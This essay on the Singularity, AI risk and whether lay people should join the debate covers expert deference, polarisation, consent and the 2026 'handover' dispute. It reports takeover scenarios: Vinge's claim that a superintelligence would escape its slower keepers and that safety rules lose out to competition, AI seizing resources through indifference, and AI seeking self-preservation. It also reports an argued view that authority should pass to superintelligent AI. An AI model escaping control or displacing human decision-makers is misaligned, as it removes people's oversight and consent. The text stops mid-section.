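# Non-experts in the AI risk debate, and how science fiction shapes public expectations of the Singularity

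## The Singularity, AI risk and the two questions about the public

The Singularity is a predicted point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. AI risk here means the risk that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. People often discuss the two together because a machine more intelligent than any human may also be impossible to control, but they are separate claims. Some of the best-known believers in the Singularity look forward to it, and a person can worry about losing control of AI without expecting a sudden leap in its abilities.

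The Singularity and AI risk are no longer topics only for specialists. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reported that Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, had said on a podcast released on 6 December 2026 that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity". Altman added that governments would need to limit how far AI may outgrow people's ability to understand it. In a democracy, such limits are a matter for voters. Almost none of them have any training in AI, and many probably first met the idea of machines taking over in a cinema. This raises the questions of whether they should take part in the debate and how science fiction has shaped their expectations. Both questions depend on which of several meanings people give to the Singularity.

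### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computing, raised the prospect early. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Turing's expectation in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war, gave the prospect its best-known mechanism, the intelligence explosion, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good's reasoning goes like this:

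1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and so improve on itself.
4. Its successors could do the same, each better than the last, until they had left human intelligence far behind.
5. People would then never need to invent anything again, so long as the first machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

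Most of Good's argument holds up. If the first ultraintelligent machine is a better designer than the people who built it, it ought to be able to improve on their best work, which is the machine itself. Its successor ought to be able to do the same. But an "explosion" does not follow, because improvements can continue forever and still add up to little. For example, gains of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on never total more than one. An explosion requires that the gains not shrink too quickly or take longer and longer to arrive, and Good's argument does not estimate how quickly they would shrink or how long they would take.

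Dvorsky and Naam argued over this gap in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?* Naam, a novelist who accepts that smarter-than-human machines are possible, pointed out that many hard computing problems require exponentially more computing power for roughly linear progress. Dvorsky argued that progress need not be infinite, because a rapid jump to a very high level would be enough to put the machines beyond prediction and control. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*, a recent refinement of Good's idea, makes the disagreement easier to handle by replacing his single feedback loop with three, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology, or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because it only requires training new models, while the production loop requires new factories. An explosion could therefore begin in software alone, but it could also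 stall at that stage.

Good wanted the machine to be built, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains that people who quote the famous passage usually leave out this claim and the condition about docility. Barrat also found a biographical note that Good wrote in 1998 and never read aloud. Good's argument had not changed in the thirty-three years since the paper, but he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would stop anyone from preventing a takeover by the machines.

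### Vinge, Kurzweil and three meanings of one word

Good did not call any of this a singularity. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word in the 1950s for a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as people know them, but Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, attached it to superhuman intelligence. According to his own list of publications, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge first wrote about the Singularity in the magazine *Omni* in 1983. He used the idea in his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*. The essay that made the idea famous began as a talk at a symposium sponsored by NASA.

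In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would be created within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. It might be a computer, but a network might also "wake up" together with its users, people and computers might become linked closely enough to count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain. In each case, the new minds would drive progress faster than people can and would build still greater minds in even less time. Vinge compared the change to the gap between humans and other animals. Animals adapt at about the speed of natural selection, while people can try out possibilities in their heads thousands of times faster. He wrote that after a similar step upwards, "our old models must be discarded".

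According to Vinge, science fiction writers ran into this problem before most people. Authors of "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail what technology might do, and more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their galactic empires millions of years ahead, but careful extrapolation now led them to something unknowable in the near future. This is one novelist's testimony, with no survey behind it. Still, it matters for anyone who learns about the Singularity from stories, because an author who gives a superhuman mind motives and plans that an audience can follow leaves out the unknowability that Vinge thought defined the event.

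Vinge was pessimistic about controlling superintelligent machines. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over the years, he argued, the prisoner would surely find a way out. He thought built-in rules would not help much either, because rules strict enough to work would make the machine less capable, and competition would favour versions without them. He considered human extinction one possible result. But he allowed that the Singularity might never come, in which case he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work.

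Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, is far more optimistic and far more exact. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next, so the pace of progress doubles about every decade. At that rate, the first decade of this century counts as twenty years of progress at the pace of 2000, the second as forty, and the third as eighty. Continuing the doubling gives 20,460 years of progress for the whole century, which matches his figure of about twenty thousand. The weak point is that nobody has an agreed measure of "progress" in general. Computing power per dollar, by contrast, can be measured, and in his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil puts the gain since 2005 at about 11,200-fold.

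Kurzweil bases his dates on the curve. In 1999 he predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which people converse with a machine in text and cannot tell it from a human. He expects the Singularity around 2045, by which he means the moment when people merge with AI and expand their intelligence millions of times over. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which always seems to be twenty years away. The comparison fits Kurzweil poorly, since he has kept the same date for the Turing test since 1999.

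Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, sorted such claims into three schools, and the discussion site LessWrong pairs each with a founder:

- *Accelerating change* (Kurzweil): technology feeds on itself and speeds up along a fairly smooth curve.
- *The event horizon* (Vinge): once there are minds greater than ours, people cannot foresee what happens. The name comes from the boundary of a black hole, which hides whatever lies inside.
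- *The intelligence explosion* (Good): machines design better machines, which design better ones still.

The claims about an intelligence explosion, accelerating progress and the limits of foresight are easy to confuse, but they do not entail one another. An intelligence explosion could follow a century of slow progress, and steady acceleration could continue for decades without an explosion. Kurzweil and Vinge flatly disagree about foresight. Both predicted roughly when the Singularity would come, but only Kurzweil thinks people can also say meaningful things about life after it.

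Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, found acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence in every careful account of the Singularity. Eden also found that the accounts split between two scenarios, a difference that matters more to a lay reader. In one, software becomes superintelligent and may threaten human existence. In the other, people become superintelligent by merging with technology, and overcome disease and ageing. Someone who says they fear the Singularity, or hope for it, may have only one of these scenarios in mind. Dvorsky and Naam agreed on little else, but both were ready to stop using the word "Singularity".

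### The robot uprising

Most people know a different version, from stories about made creatures that threaten their makers. Such stories are much older than computers; *Machine Smart*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, traces them back to the golems of the Talmud. Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein* in 1818. In 1920 the Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in the play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers revolt and wipe out humanity. Isaac Asimov's robot stories, from the 1940s on, instead feature machines with built-in laws to keep them safe, and the plots are about what happens when those laws conflict or misfire. In the 1960s the dangerous machine became a single computer, such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999) then brought back the war between people and machines.

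In *The Terminator*, a military system called Skynet sends killer robots to hunt down the survivors of a nuclear war. In *The Matrix*, machines farm human bodies for electricity. The enemy in both films is hostile, its aims are easy to grasp, and people can fight it with some hope of winning. Little of this appears in the arguments of Good or Vinge. The machines they describe could be dangerous without hatred or robot bodies, and people would have little chance against something that thinks a million times faster than they do.

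Eden reports that nearly all serious accounts of the Singularity reject the idea of a machine uprising and attribute the danger to an AI's indifference to people. Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* likewise describes the danger as an AI that is extremely good at achieving something other than what people want. Such a system might take land, energy or materials that people need to live, without feeling anything towards them.

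The distinction between the uprising and the Singularity does not, however, separate fiction from science. Good ends his own passage, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, by remarking that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously", because so few people outside the genre had made his point. *Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines* (1991), an article from the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association, introduced the problem of control through *Colossus*, a novel about a computer that manages America's nuclear weapons, and called the novel's scenario plausible. Critics also disagree about how to classify the stories. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, calls HAL "malign", while Eden lists *2001* among the subtler and more rational treatments.

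Science fiction also influences science. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a hostile survey of speculation about AI, describes several generations of scientists and engineers who took inspiration from Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke, Ursula K. Le Guin and others. Journalists mix science and fiction when they explain the subject. In Sanders's summary of the intelligence explosion, for example, the AI "develops a need for self-preservation". Some theorists do expect advanced AI to protect itself, but Good's argument doesn't depend on that assumption.

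### Who is an expert, and what counts as taking part

Four groups have a claim to expertise on AI risk, and each knows a different part of it. Machine learning researchers build and train AI systems, and know best what those systems can do now. AI safety researchers study how such systems go wrong and how people might keep them under control. Forecasters estimate the chances of future events, and the good ones have a track record. Governance scholars work on laws, treaties and institutions, and may never have trained a model. Each group can help answer whether advanced AI could escape human control and what anyone should do about it. But a skilled engineer may have no special insight into what 2045 will be like, and a forecaster with an excellent record on elections may not understand how a model learns.

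A non-expert, or lay person, has no professional training in AI (including its governance), AI safety or forecasting. Most surgeons, judges, members of parliament and novelists are non-experts in this sense. Some people are hard to classify, such as Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who shaped the debate as much as anyone.

"Taking part" covers very different activities. The least demanding is holding an opinion, which a pollster may record. People who argue in public, in print or online, open their opinions to reply, but they can also spread mistakes. Campaigners press for a particular result, such as a pause in development or a new law. Voters choose between candidates who hold positions on many subjects, so a vote is an imprecise way to express a view about AI. Members of a mini-public, a group of ordinary people usually chosen by lot, hear evidence, deliberate and help write recommendations.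 An objection to one of these activities may not apply to the others. For example, someone could think that lay people should not estimate the probability of extinction and still want them to vote on how much risk a company may impose.

Several of them are also compatible with deference, which means adopting a belief because experts hold it, without judging the arguments oneself. A voter can take the probabilities from specialists and decide for herself what those probabilities justify.

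So the question of whether lay people should take part has to specify the activity and the judgement it requires. The question about fiction is relevant because people without training have to get their picture of advanced AI from somewhere. If films have taught them to look for hatred, red eyes and marching robots, they may dismiss a real danger that has none of these features or demand protection against one that does not exist, and wider participation would bring these errors into policy. If stories instead give people practice in thinking about unfamiliar futures, lay participants bring a useful skill. Fiction might also have little effect. Even if it does distort expectations, that is not automatically a reason to leave the matter to specialists, since many of them grew up on the same books.

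## The case for leaving the question to specialists

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for research that led to today's AI. Hinton and Bengio have since warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, while LeCun has dismissed such fears. A lay person cannot check their work without years of training. Her sense of who is most convincing is weak evidence of who is right, because any argument that convinces her has already failed to convince someone who knows far more than she does.

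Some philosophers conclude that people in her position should not try to settle such questions for themselves.

### Why deferring can be rational

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, began by noting that he could back up few of his own beliefs. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer without having seen the research, and that relativity is correct without being able to follow the mathematics. If such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each of them could check a smaller share of what was known. Hardwig thought this absurd. He concluded that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, if she has good reason to think someone else has done the necessary research.

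He also argued that thinking for oneself can be irrational. People have time to become well informed about only a few subjects, and if they insisted on judging everything else themselves, they would replace well-tested beliefs with crude ones. A lay person can still raise objections, and some may be good. But only someone with the expert's training can tell which ones are, so the lay person may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems right to her.

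Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig described a particle physics experiment whose report had 99 authors. About fifty physicists spent roughly fifty person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. No physicist could have done the experiment by trusting only his own work.

But Hardwig allowed exceptions. A lay person may refuse to defer if she has reason to think that an expert is biased, lying or giving in to pressure from colleagues. She cannot defer if she has no way to find out who the experts are. And if the best experts disagree, Hardwig thought she should suspend belief or admit that whatever she believes has no rational basis. She therefore has a reason not to settle the disagreement among Hinton, Bengio and LeCun herself, but she has no expert consensus to defer to either.

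### Deferring, suspending judgement or reasoning alone

Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, compared three strategies for an ordinary person who wants to believe truths and avoid falsehoods. She can adopt the view of most experts ("credulity"), suspend judgement, or assess the evidence and arguments herself, giving no weight to who holds which view ("critical thinking"). Huemer argued that critical thinking, though teachers usually recommend it, is hardly ever the best choice on public controversies.

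Suppose the experts agree on a question, and a non-expert reasons about it alone. If she reaches their conclusion, she has gained nothing over accepting it from them. If she reaches a different conclusion, she is probably wrong, since they know more and have spent longer on the question. If she cannot decide, she has probably missed a true belief that she could have had by accepting their view.

When experts disagree, a non-expert who studies the question and cannot decide might as well have suspended judgement at the start. If she does reach a firm view, she has little reason to trust it. When experts split evenly on a yes-or-no question, half of them are wrong, so the average expert has done no better than a coin toss, and she has no reason to expect to do better than that.

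Huemer supported this with a puzzle about an ordinary student, trained in critical thinking, who studies a disputed question in ethics and reports the answer. Hardly anyone would adopt the answer on the student's word. If the student's method is too unreliable for other people to rely on, why should the student rely on it?

Huemer argued against the compromise of weighing experts' opinions together with one's own. He said that people give their own impressions too much weight, so the attempt would probably do more harm than good. In *Deference to Experts*, Worsnip reports the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's objection that lay people may surely reject an expert's claim if it is obviously absurd, so their own judgement must count for something. Worsnip thinks this objection works better against a single expert than against a broad consensus, because well-established science can sound absurd too.

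Ritola (2012), in *Critical Thinking is Epistemically Responsible*, objected that people need critical thinking to defer sensibly. According to a blog post on his published article, *Critical thinking* (2020), Huemer accepted that people need it to identify the experts, and applied his advice only to the disputed issue itself. Vaidya, in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, argued that critical thinking also has a value apart from accuracy, because it helps people form a "critical identity". That may be a good reason to teach it, but it does not make a lay person's estimate of extinction risk more accurate.

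A more serious limit of Huemer's argument is that it concerns only what to believe. A government that suspends judgement on whether AI will escape control must still decide whether to allow the next model. Disagreement among experts can also be a reason to act. If half of the engineers who inspected a bridge expect it to collapse, a driver doesn't need to know which half is right before taking another route.

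### Experts outside their own field

The chemist Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against nuclear weapons. He later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers tested the idea and found no such effects, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) uses "trespassing" for cases like this, in which people competent in one field pass judgement in another where they lack the evidence or the skills.

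Ballantyne cites experiments suggesting that being good at reasoning in one field doesn't make people good at it in others, though trespassers often assume it does. In one, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve the same puzzle when it was about warfare. In another, researchers included an unanswerable question among ordinary mathematics problems for schoolchildren, asking for the age of the captain of a ship carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats. About three quarters of the children gave a number. One explained that he had answered 36 because adding was what you do in problems like this. People who make such mistakes may not notice them, because recognising a good answer takes much the same knowledge as producing one.

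A physicist or novelist who announces the probability of human extinction from AI may be making Pauling's mistake of speaking confidently outside their expertise, and so may an AI researcher. Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" if answering it takes evidence or skills from more than one field. For example, explaining the extinction of the dinosaurs involves geology and climatology as well as palaeontology. Whether AI could escape human control depends on how models learn, on computer security, and on what companies and governments would do, and few people know all of these subjects well. Ballantyne recommends that experts learn the other fields, become less confident, or work with colleagues who can correct them. His argument therefore supports relying on mixed teams rather than any single profession.

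Ballantyne sets lay people aside in this paper, but his reasoning seems to apply to them more strongly, since they have even less of the relevant evidence. He objects to holding a confident opinion about a question, but not to investigating it, so on his view a lay person who reads about AI risk and asks awkward questions does nothing wrong.

Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than philosophers have recognised, although they still need a good sense of how and to whom to defer. The economics writer Noah Smith asks in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. The question is awkward for AI risk because outsiders did so much to start the subject. When Good published his argument about the intelligence explosion in 1965, there was no field of AI safety, so a strict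 rule against trespassing would have kept everyone from raising the problem.

### How a novice can choose between experts

Hardwig's and Huemer's arguments both depend on lay people being able to find the experts, and Worsnip points out that this creates a dilemma. If "expert" means anyone with the status of one, experts are easy to find but may not deserve trust. If it means someone who is actually reliable, experts deserve trust but are hard to find, because checking whether they have been right seems to require already knowing the subject.

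Simpson and Handfield (2025), in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, criticise the philosopher Neil Levy for defending reliance on status. As they read him, it is rational to defer, largely uncritically, to the people one's own community treats as authorities, because humanity has learned much more by copying than by solitary inquiry. They object that this would make it rational to believe that the earth is a few thousand years old because a preacher says so. Levy (2025) replied in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism* that they had badly mischaracterised his view. Whatever Levy meant, the objection matters for AI. One person's favourite podcaster may call AI risk a hoax while another person's friends all expect doom, and deferring to their own circles would leave each with the view they started with.

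In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how someone could have good grounds for trusting one expert over another while remaining a novice. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Novices find it hard to judge experts' arguments directly, because they usually cannot tell whether the technical premises are true. But if one expert in a debate answers every point and the other never manages to answer back, a novice can take that as some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warned that this evidence is easy to misread, since a practised debater can seem better informed than he is.

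Credentials show that other experts consider someone competent, so they are only as reliable as the field that awards them. They also don't help people choose between winners of the same prize.

An outsider can more easily investigate experts' interests. Goldman cited a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But a whole field can share a bias, for example by exaggerating its results to attract funding, and a novice will find that hard to notice. With AI, she would have to consider that some researchers work for companies that sell it, while others have grants that depend on its being dangerous.

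Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence. They also offer a way out of Worsnip's dilemma, because anybody may be able to check later a claim that only experts can assess today. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't, and can then vouch for other experts. Anyone can check forecasts of what AI models will be able to do next year in this way, but nobody can check a forecast of human extinction in time for the result to be useful. A good record on short-term forecasts may not carry over to forecasts of extinction.

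### Why a head count means little

Counting the experts on each side can mislead a novice, though it looks like a simpler method. Goldman's counterexample is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once the novice knows what the guru thinks, she learns nothing new from the agreement of a thousand followers.

Goldman proved the point with probabilities. The strength of an expert's opinion as evidence is the chance that she would hold it if it were true, divided by the chance that she would hold it if it were false. Suppose those chances are 80% and 20%. The ratio is 4, so a novice who started at even odds should now be 80% confident. If a second expert agrees, the novice should multiply by another ratio: the chance of his agreeing with the first expert if she is right, divided by the chance of his agreeing with her if she is wrong. Some invented figures show how much depends on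 how he formed his opinion:

| The second expert | Chance of agreeing if the first is right | Chance of agreeing if the first is wrong | Novice's confidence after hearing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied the question independently | 80% | 20% | 94% |
| Checked the first expert's reasoning | 90% | 60% | 86% |
| Usually repeats what the first expert says | 90% | 90% | 80% |

A second expert's agreement with the first adds no evidence if he is just as likely to agree when she is wrong as when she is right. This can be true even if he sometimes disagrees with her, and a hundred more experts like him would add nothing either. A small group of independent experts can therefore outweigh a large group who follow a few leaders. Goldman would not, for example, tell a novice to side with creationists if they came to outnumber evolutionary scientists.

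According to Worsnip, Lackey replies that real experts never merely copy one another. They check one another's work to some extent, so each adds something. Goldman himself thought that a novice might reasonably presume this of scientists. But the novice would still need to know how much each one adds, and a survey or an open letter usually records what experts think but not how they came to think it.

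### Polarization and slogans

Even if lay people could reason well about AI risk individually, bringing millions of them into the debate might make policy worse. *Preventing AI Safety Politicization*, a post addressed to the effective altruism community, uses a distinction from the political scientists Baumgartner and Jones. While an issue stays within a small circle of officials, committees and interest groups, people treat it as technical and policy changes gradually. Once parties start fighting over it, policy can change suddenly and for ideological reasons.

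The post's example is gun control in the United States, which was mostly a matter of crime prevention until the National Rifle Association turned to defending the right to bear arms at its 1977 convention. Gun control then became part of party identity, and laws grew more extreme on both sides. According to the post, if one party came to oppose AI safety measures on principle, there would be little hope of averting the dangers of AI in the long run.

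AI shows some signs of becoming a partisan issue in America, but not yet on risk. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans considered AI very or extremely risky for society. But The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that Democrats had turned sharply against AI companies since 2024, when the two parties' supporters viewed them about equally, while Republicans had grown more positive. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes a study in which attitudes to AI were also dividing along party lines.

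Politicians fit this pattern less well. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that both parties were split over AI. The socialist Bernie Sanders and the populist Steve Bannon were hostile to it, while Donald Trump and the Democratic governor Josh Shapiro favoured it. An analyst quoted in ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse* said of a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center that "the demand for regulation is not a partisan issue". The dispute over the companies could still spread to the risk itself.

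Another worry is that mass politics rewards whatever message moves people to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a trial with 3,467 British adults in which human extinction increased people's willingness to act less than any other AI harm did. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) accordingly advises campaigners to lead with concrete harms. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), a report on focus groups, likewise recommends starting with jobs, data centres and harm to children, and leaving catastrophe until the end. A movement built on such messages might win protections for children but do nothing to prevent loss of control of AI.

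But excluding the public would not necessarily prevent polarisation. An organised interest group polarised the gun debate, and such groups also take part in discussions that are closed to the public. The post says protection of the ozone layer largely escaped partisanship because the evidence was clear and industry cooperated. It even recommends informing the public about AI and holding forums in which experts often deliberate alongside lay citizens. Engagious also found that its story worked with both conservatives and liberals, so a message designed for a mass audience need not be divisive.

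### What would have to be true of AI risk

Almost everyone is content to leave eclipse predictions to astronomers. Astronomers are easy to identify, their predictions come true, they agree with one another, and they gain nothing by misleading anyone about the date.

The case for leaving AI risk to specialists depends on several conditions. There would have to be a recognisable group of people who together understood the technology and the institutions around it. They would need a good record of foreseeing how AI affects the world, which is a different skill from building it. Most of them would have to agree, for reasons they had checked themselves. They could have interests of their own, as long as these did not distort their judgement so much that a lay person would do better without their advice. If all these conditions held, a lay person who overruled the specialists on the size of the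 risk would almost certainly be making a mistake. If the specialists met every condition except agreement, Hardwig and Huemer would tell her to suspend judgement, and the specialists would have no common answer to give a government.

The case for leaving the question to specialists also requires the question to be purely factual. Worsnip notes that an epidemiologist who knows how a virus spreads has no special expertise in how to weigh infections against the disruption of a child's education. Similarly, AI specialists might establish that a new system carried a 2% chance of catastrophe and still have no special authority on whether its benefits were worth that risk.

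## The case for public participation

Anyone who accepts a 2% chance of human extinction accepts it for eight billion people, almost none of whom took part in the decision. Some supporters of public participation think this is unfair. Others argue that specialists have no particular skill at the value judgements involved, or that decisions turn out better when more people help to make them. Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the rest.

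### The argument from consent

A surgeon needs a patient's permission to operate, even if she knows far better than the patient whether the operation is wise. By the same principle, people whom AI might kill are entitled to refuse the risk, even if they know little about how AI works.

The best-known demand of this kind is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the campaign group published in October 2025. By superintelligence it means AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The Statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and sets two conditions for lifting it:

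1. Scientists must have reached "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".
2. There must also be "strong public buy-in".

The second condition gives the public a veto over lifting the prohibition, even if every computer scientist agreed that superintelligence would be safe. In its press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute complained that companies were pursuing potentially dangerous technology without "broad public consent".

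The Statement has more than 71,000 signatures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that the signatories include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and public figures from both left and right. But signatories are self-selected, so they aren't a representative sample of the public. A poll by the organisers is better evidence of public opinion. It found that 64% agreed with the Statement and 5% supported the status quo, according to the blogger Mowshowitz in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

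The Statement has no test for "strong public buy-in". The phrase could mean a majority in a poll, a referendum or an act of parliament, in one country or in all of them. The choice of countries matters because an American majority cannot consent on behalf of Indians or Brazilians, who would face the same risk of extinction.

One patient can also refuse surgery while another accepts it, but nobody can opt out of human extinction. If everyone had to consent to the risk, any one person could block superintelligence. Someone whose disease superintelligence might have cured could likewise block the prohibition. Some collective procedure has to replace individual consent, and democracies ordinarily use voting. The argument therefore supports a right to take part in the decision, but not a right to get the outcome one wants.

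Americans seem to want a say in the future of AI. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported a poll of 1,502 registered voters in which Democrats and Republicans agreed that the public should decide that future, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley. However, a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against, commissioned the poll. Few people would side with the billionaires, either. The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about, so they may want a say without wanting to spend much time on it.

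Some industry leaders accept the principle of public participation, at least in public statements. Altman told leaders of the G7 countries that companies like his develop the technology and "the citizens of the free world make the rules". TechRound compared this to handing someone a lit firework and telling them it is up to them how to handle it. The comparison is fair, because consent means little unless people can refuse before the technology exists.

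### How much risk to accept

Specialists can estimate a risk, but no measurement shows how large a risk is acceptable. The philosopher Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argued that the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. NASA managers aimed for no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a Space Shuttle. After *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price suggested this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk from AI that might threaten the whole species.

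With eight billion people alive, a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction means 800 expected deaths. A 1 in 100,000 chance means 80,000, and a 2% chance means 160 million. This arithmetic does not determine which of these risks is acceptable. Extinction risk also differs from the risk of flying, because air passengers choose to fly and a crash leaves the rest of humanity alive. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than the deaths it involves, because it also prevents all future generations, would want a lower limit than Price's. Someone with a fatal disease that AI might cure could reasonably want a higher one.

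Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on how the consequences of a mistake affect what people should do. Emergency doctors accept many false alarms to avoid sending a heart attack patient home, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. The doctors and the courts may be equally uncertain, but they act differently because they fear different errors.

People who want to run a risk are also poorly placed to decide how much of it is acceptable. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which discusses fears that a particle collider might cause a global disaster, warned against assuming that "every interesting experiment must be carried out" and using risk analysis to justify that conclusion. AI companies have far more money at stake than the physicists did. Still, Price's first rule for dealing with new risks is to listen to experts,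 and a limit set by the public is useless unless someone can work out whether a given system falls within it.

### Whether to hand decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether people should keep making decisions that AI could make better. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on a view common inside Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Some employees there believed that humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reasoned that if AI proves better than people at curing diseases and preventing disasters, withholding control from it would be irrational and perhaps wrong. Supporters of this view make a similar argument about self-driving cars, saying that people should drive less if the cars prove safer than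 human drivers.

Mills also listed remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that seemed to point the same way. In February he said people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if humans made worse decisions. Rivals objected to the general idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that nobody should accept a "'handover' of society to AI", and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

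Amodei replied the same day, but Axios stood by its report. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei opposed letting AI govern society but often favoured letting it do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

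Amodei's reply did not convince everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that readers could reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supported a handover. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, called the Axios framing uncharitable and found the reply consistent with Amodei's other public statements. He added that the companies had no better plan than a handover, though most of their leaders knew people did not want one.

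No technical result could settle whether AI should govern. Self-driving cars can be compared with human drivers because nearly everyone agrees that a car should arrive without hurting anyone. People disagree about what a government should do, so the claim that AI would govern better has no clear meaning until someone chooses a standard. People may also prefer to make decisions together, even if AI would make better ones.

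Many Americans seem not to want the futures that AI companies present as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes a Blue Rose Research poll that asked roughly 2,000 adults about these futures. In the poll, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI.

Whether humans hand control to AI depends on what companies and governments do, and that depends partly on whether voters try to stop them. If a handover were inevitable, there would be little point in asking the public about it. Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, calls the belief that it is inevitable the industry's "silent consensus", and rejects the belief himself. In a lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry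 share this belief without agreeing that a handover would be good.

A bigger difficulty is that the public may never face one overall decision about handing government to AI. A country could automate hospital waiting lists, then welfare payments, then policing, each for sensible reasons, and end up with AI running most of its government. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, asks at what point most of humanity would consent to such a future. Amodei's distinction between tasks and government does not answer this question, because governing consists largely of tasks.

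### Whether lay people can judge experts

Voters who set a limit on risk still have to know whom to believe about how large the risk is. The philosopher Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argued that lay people can work this out by checking the people who vouch for a climate model, even though they cannot check the model itself.

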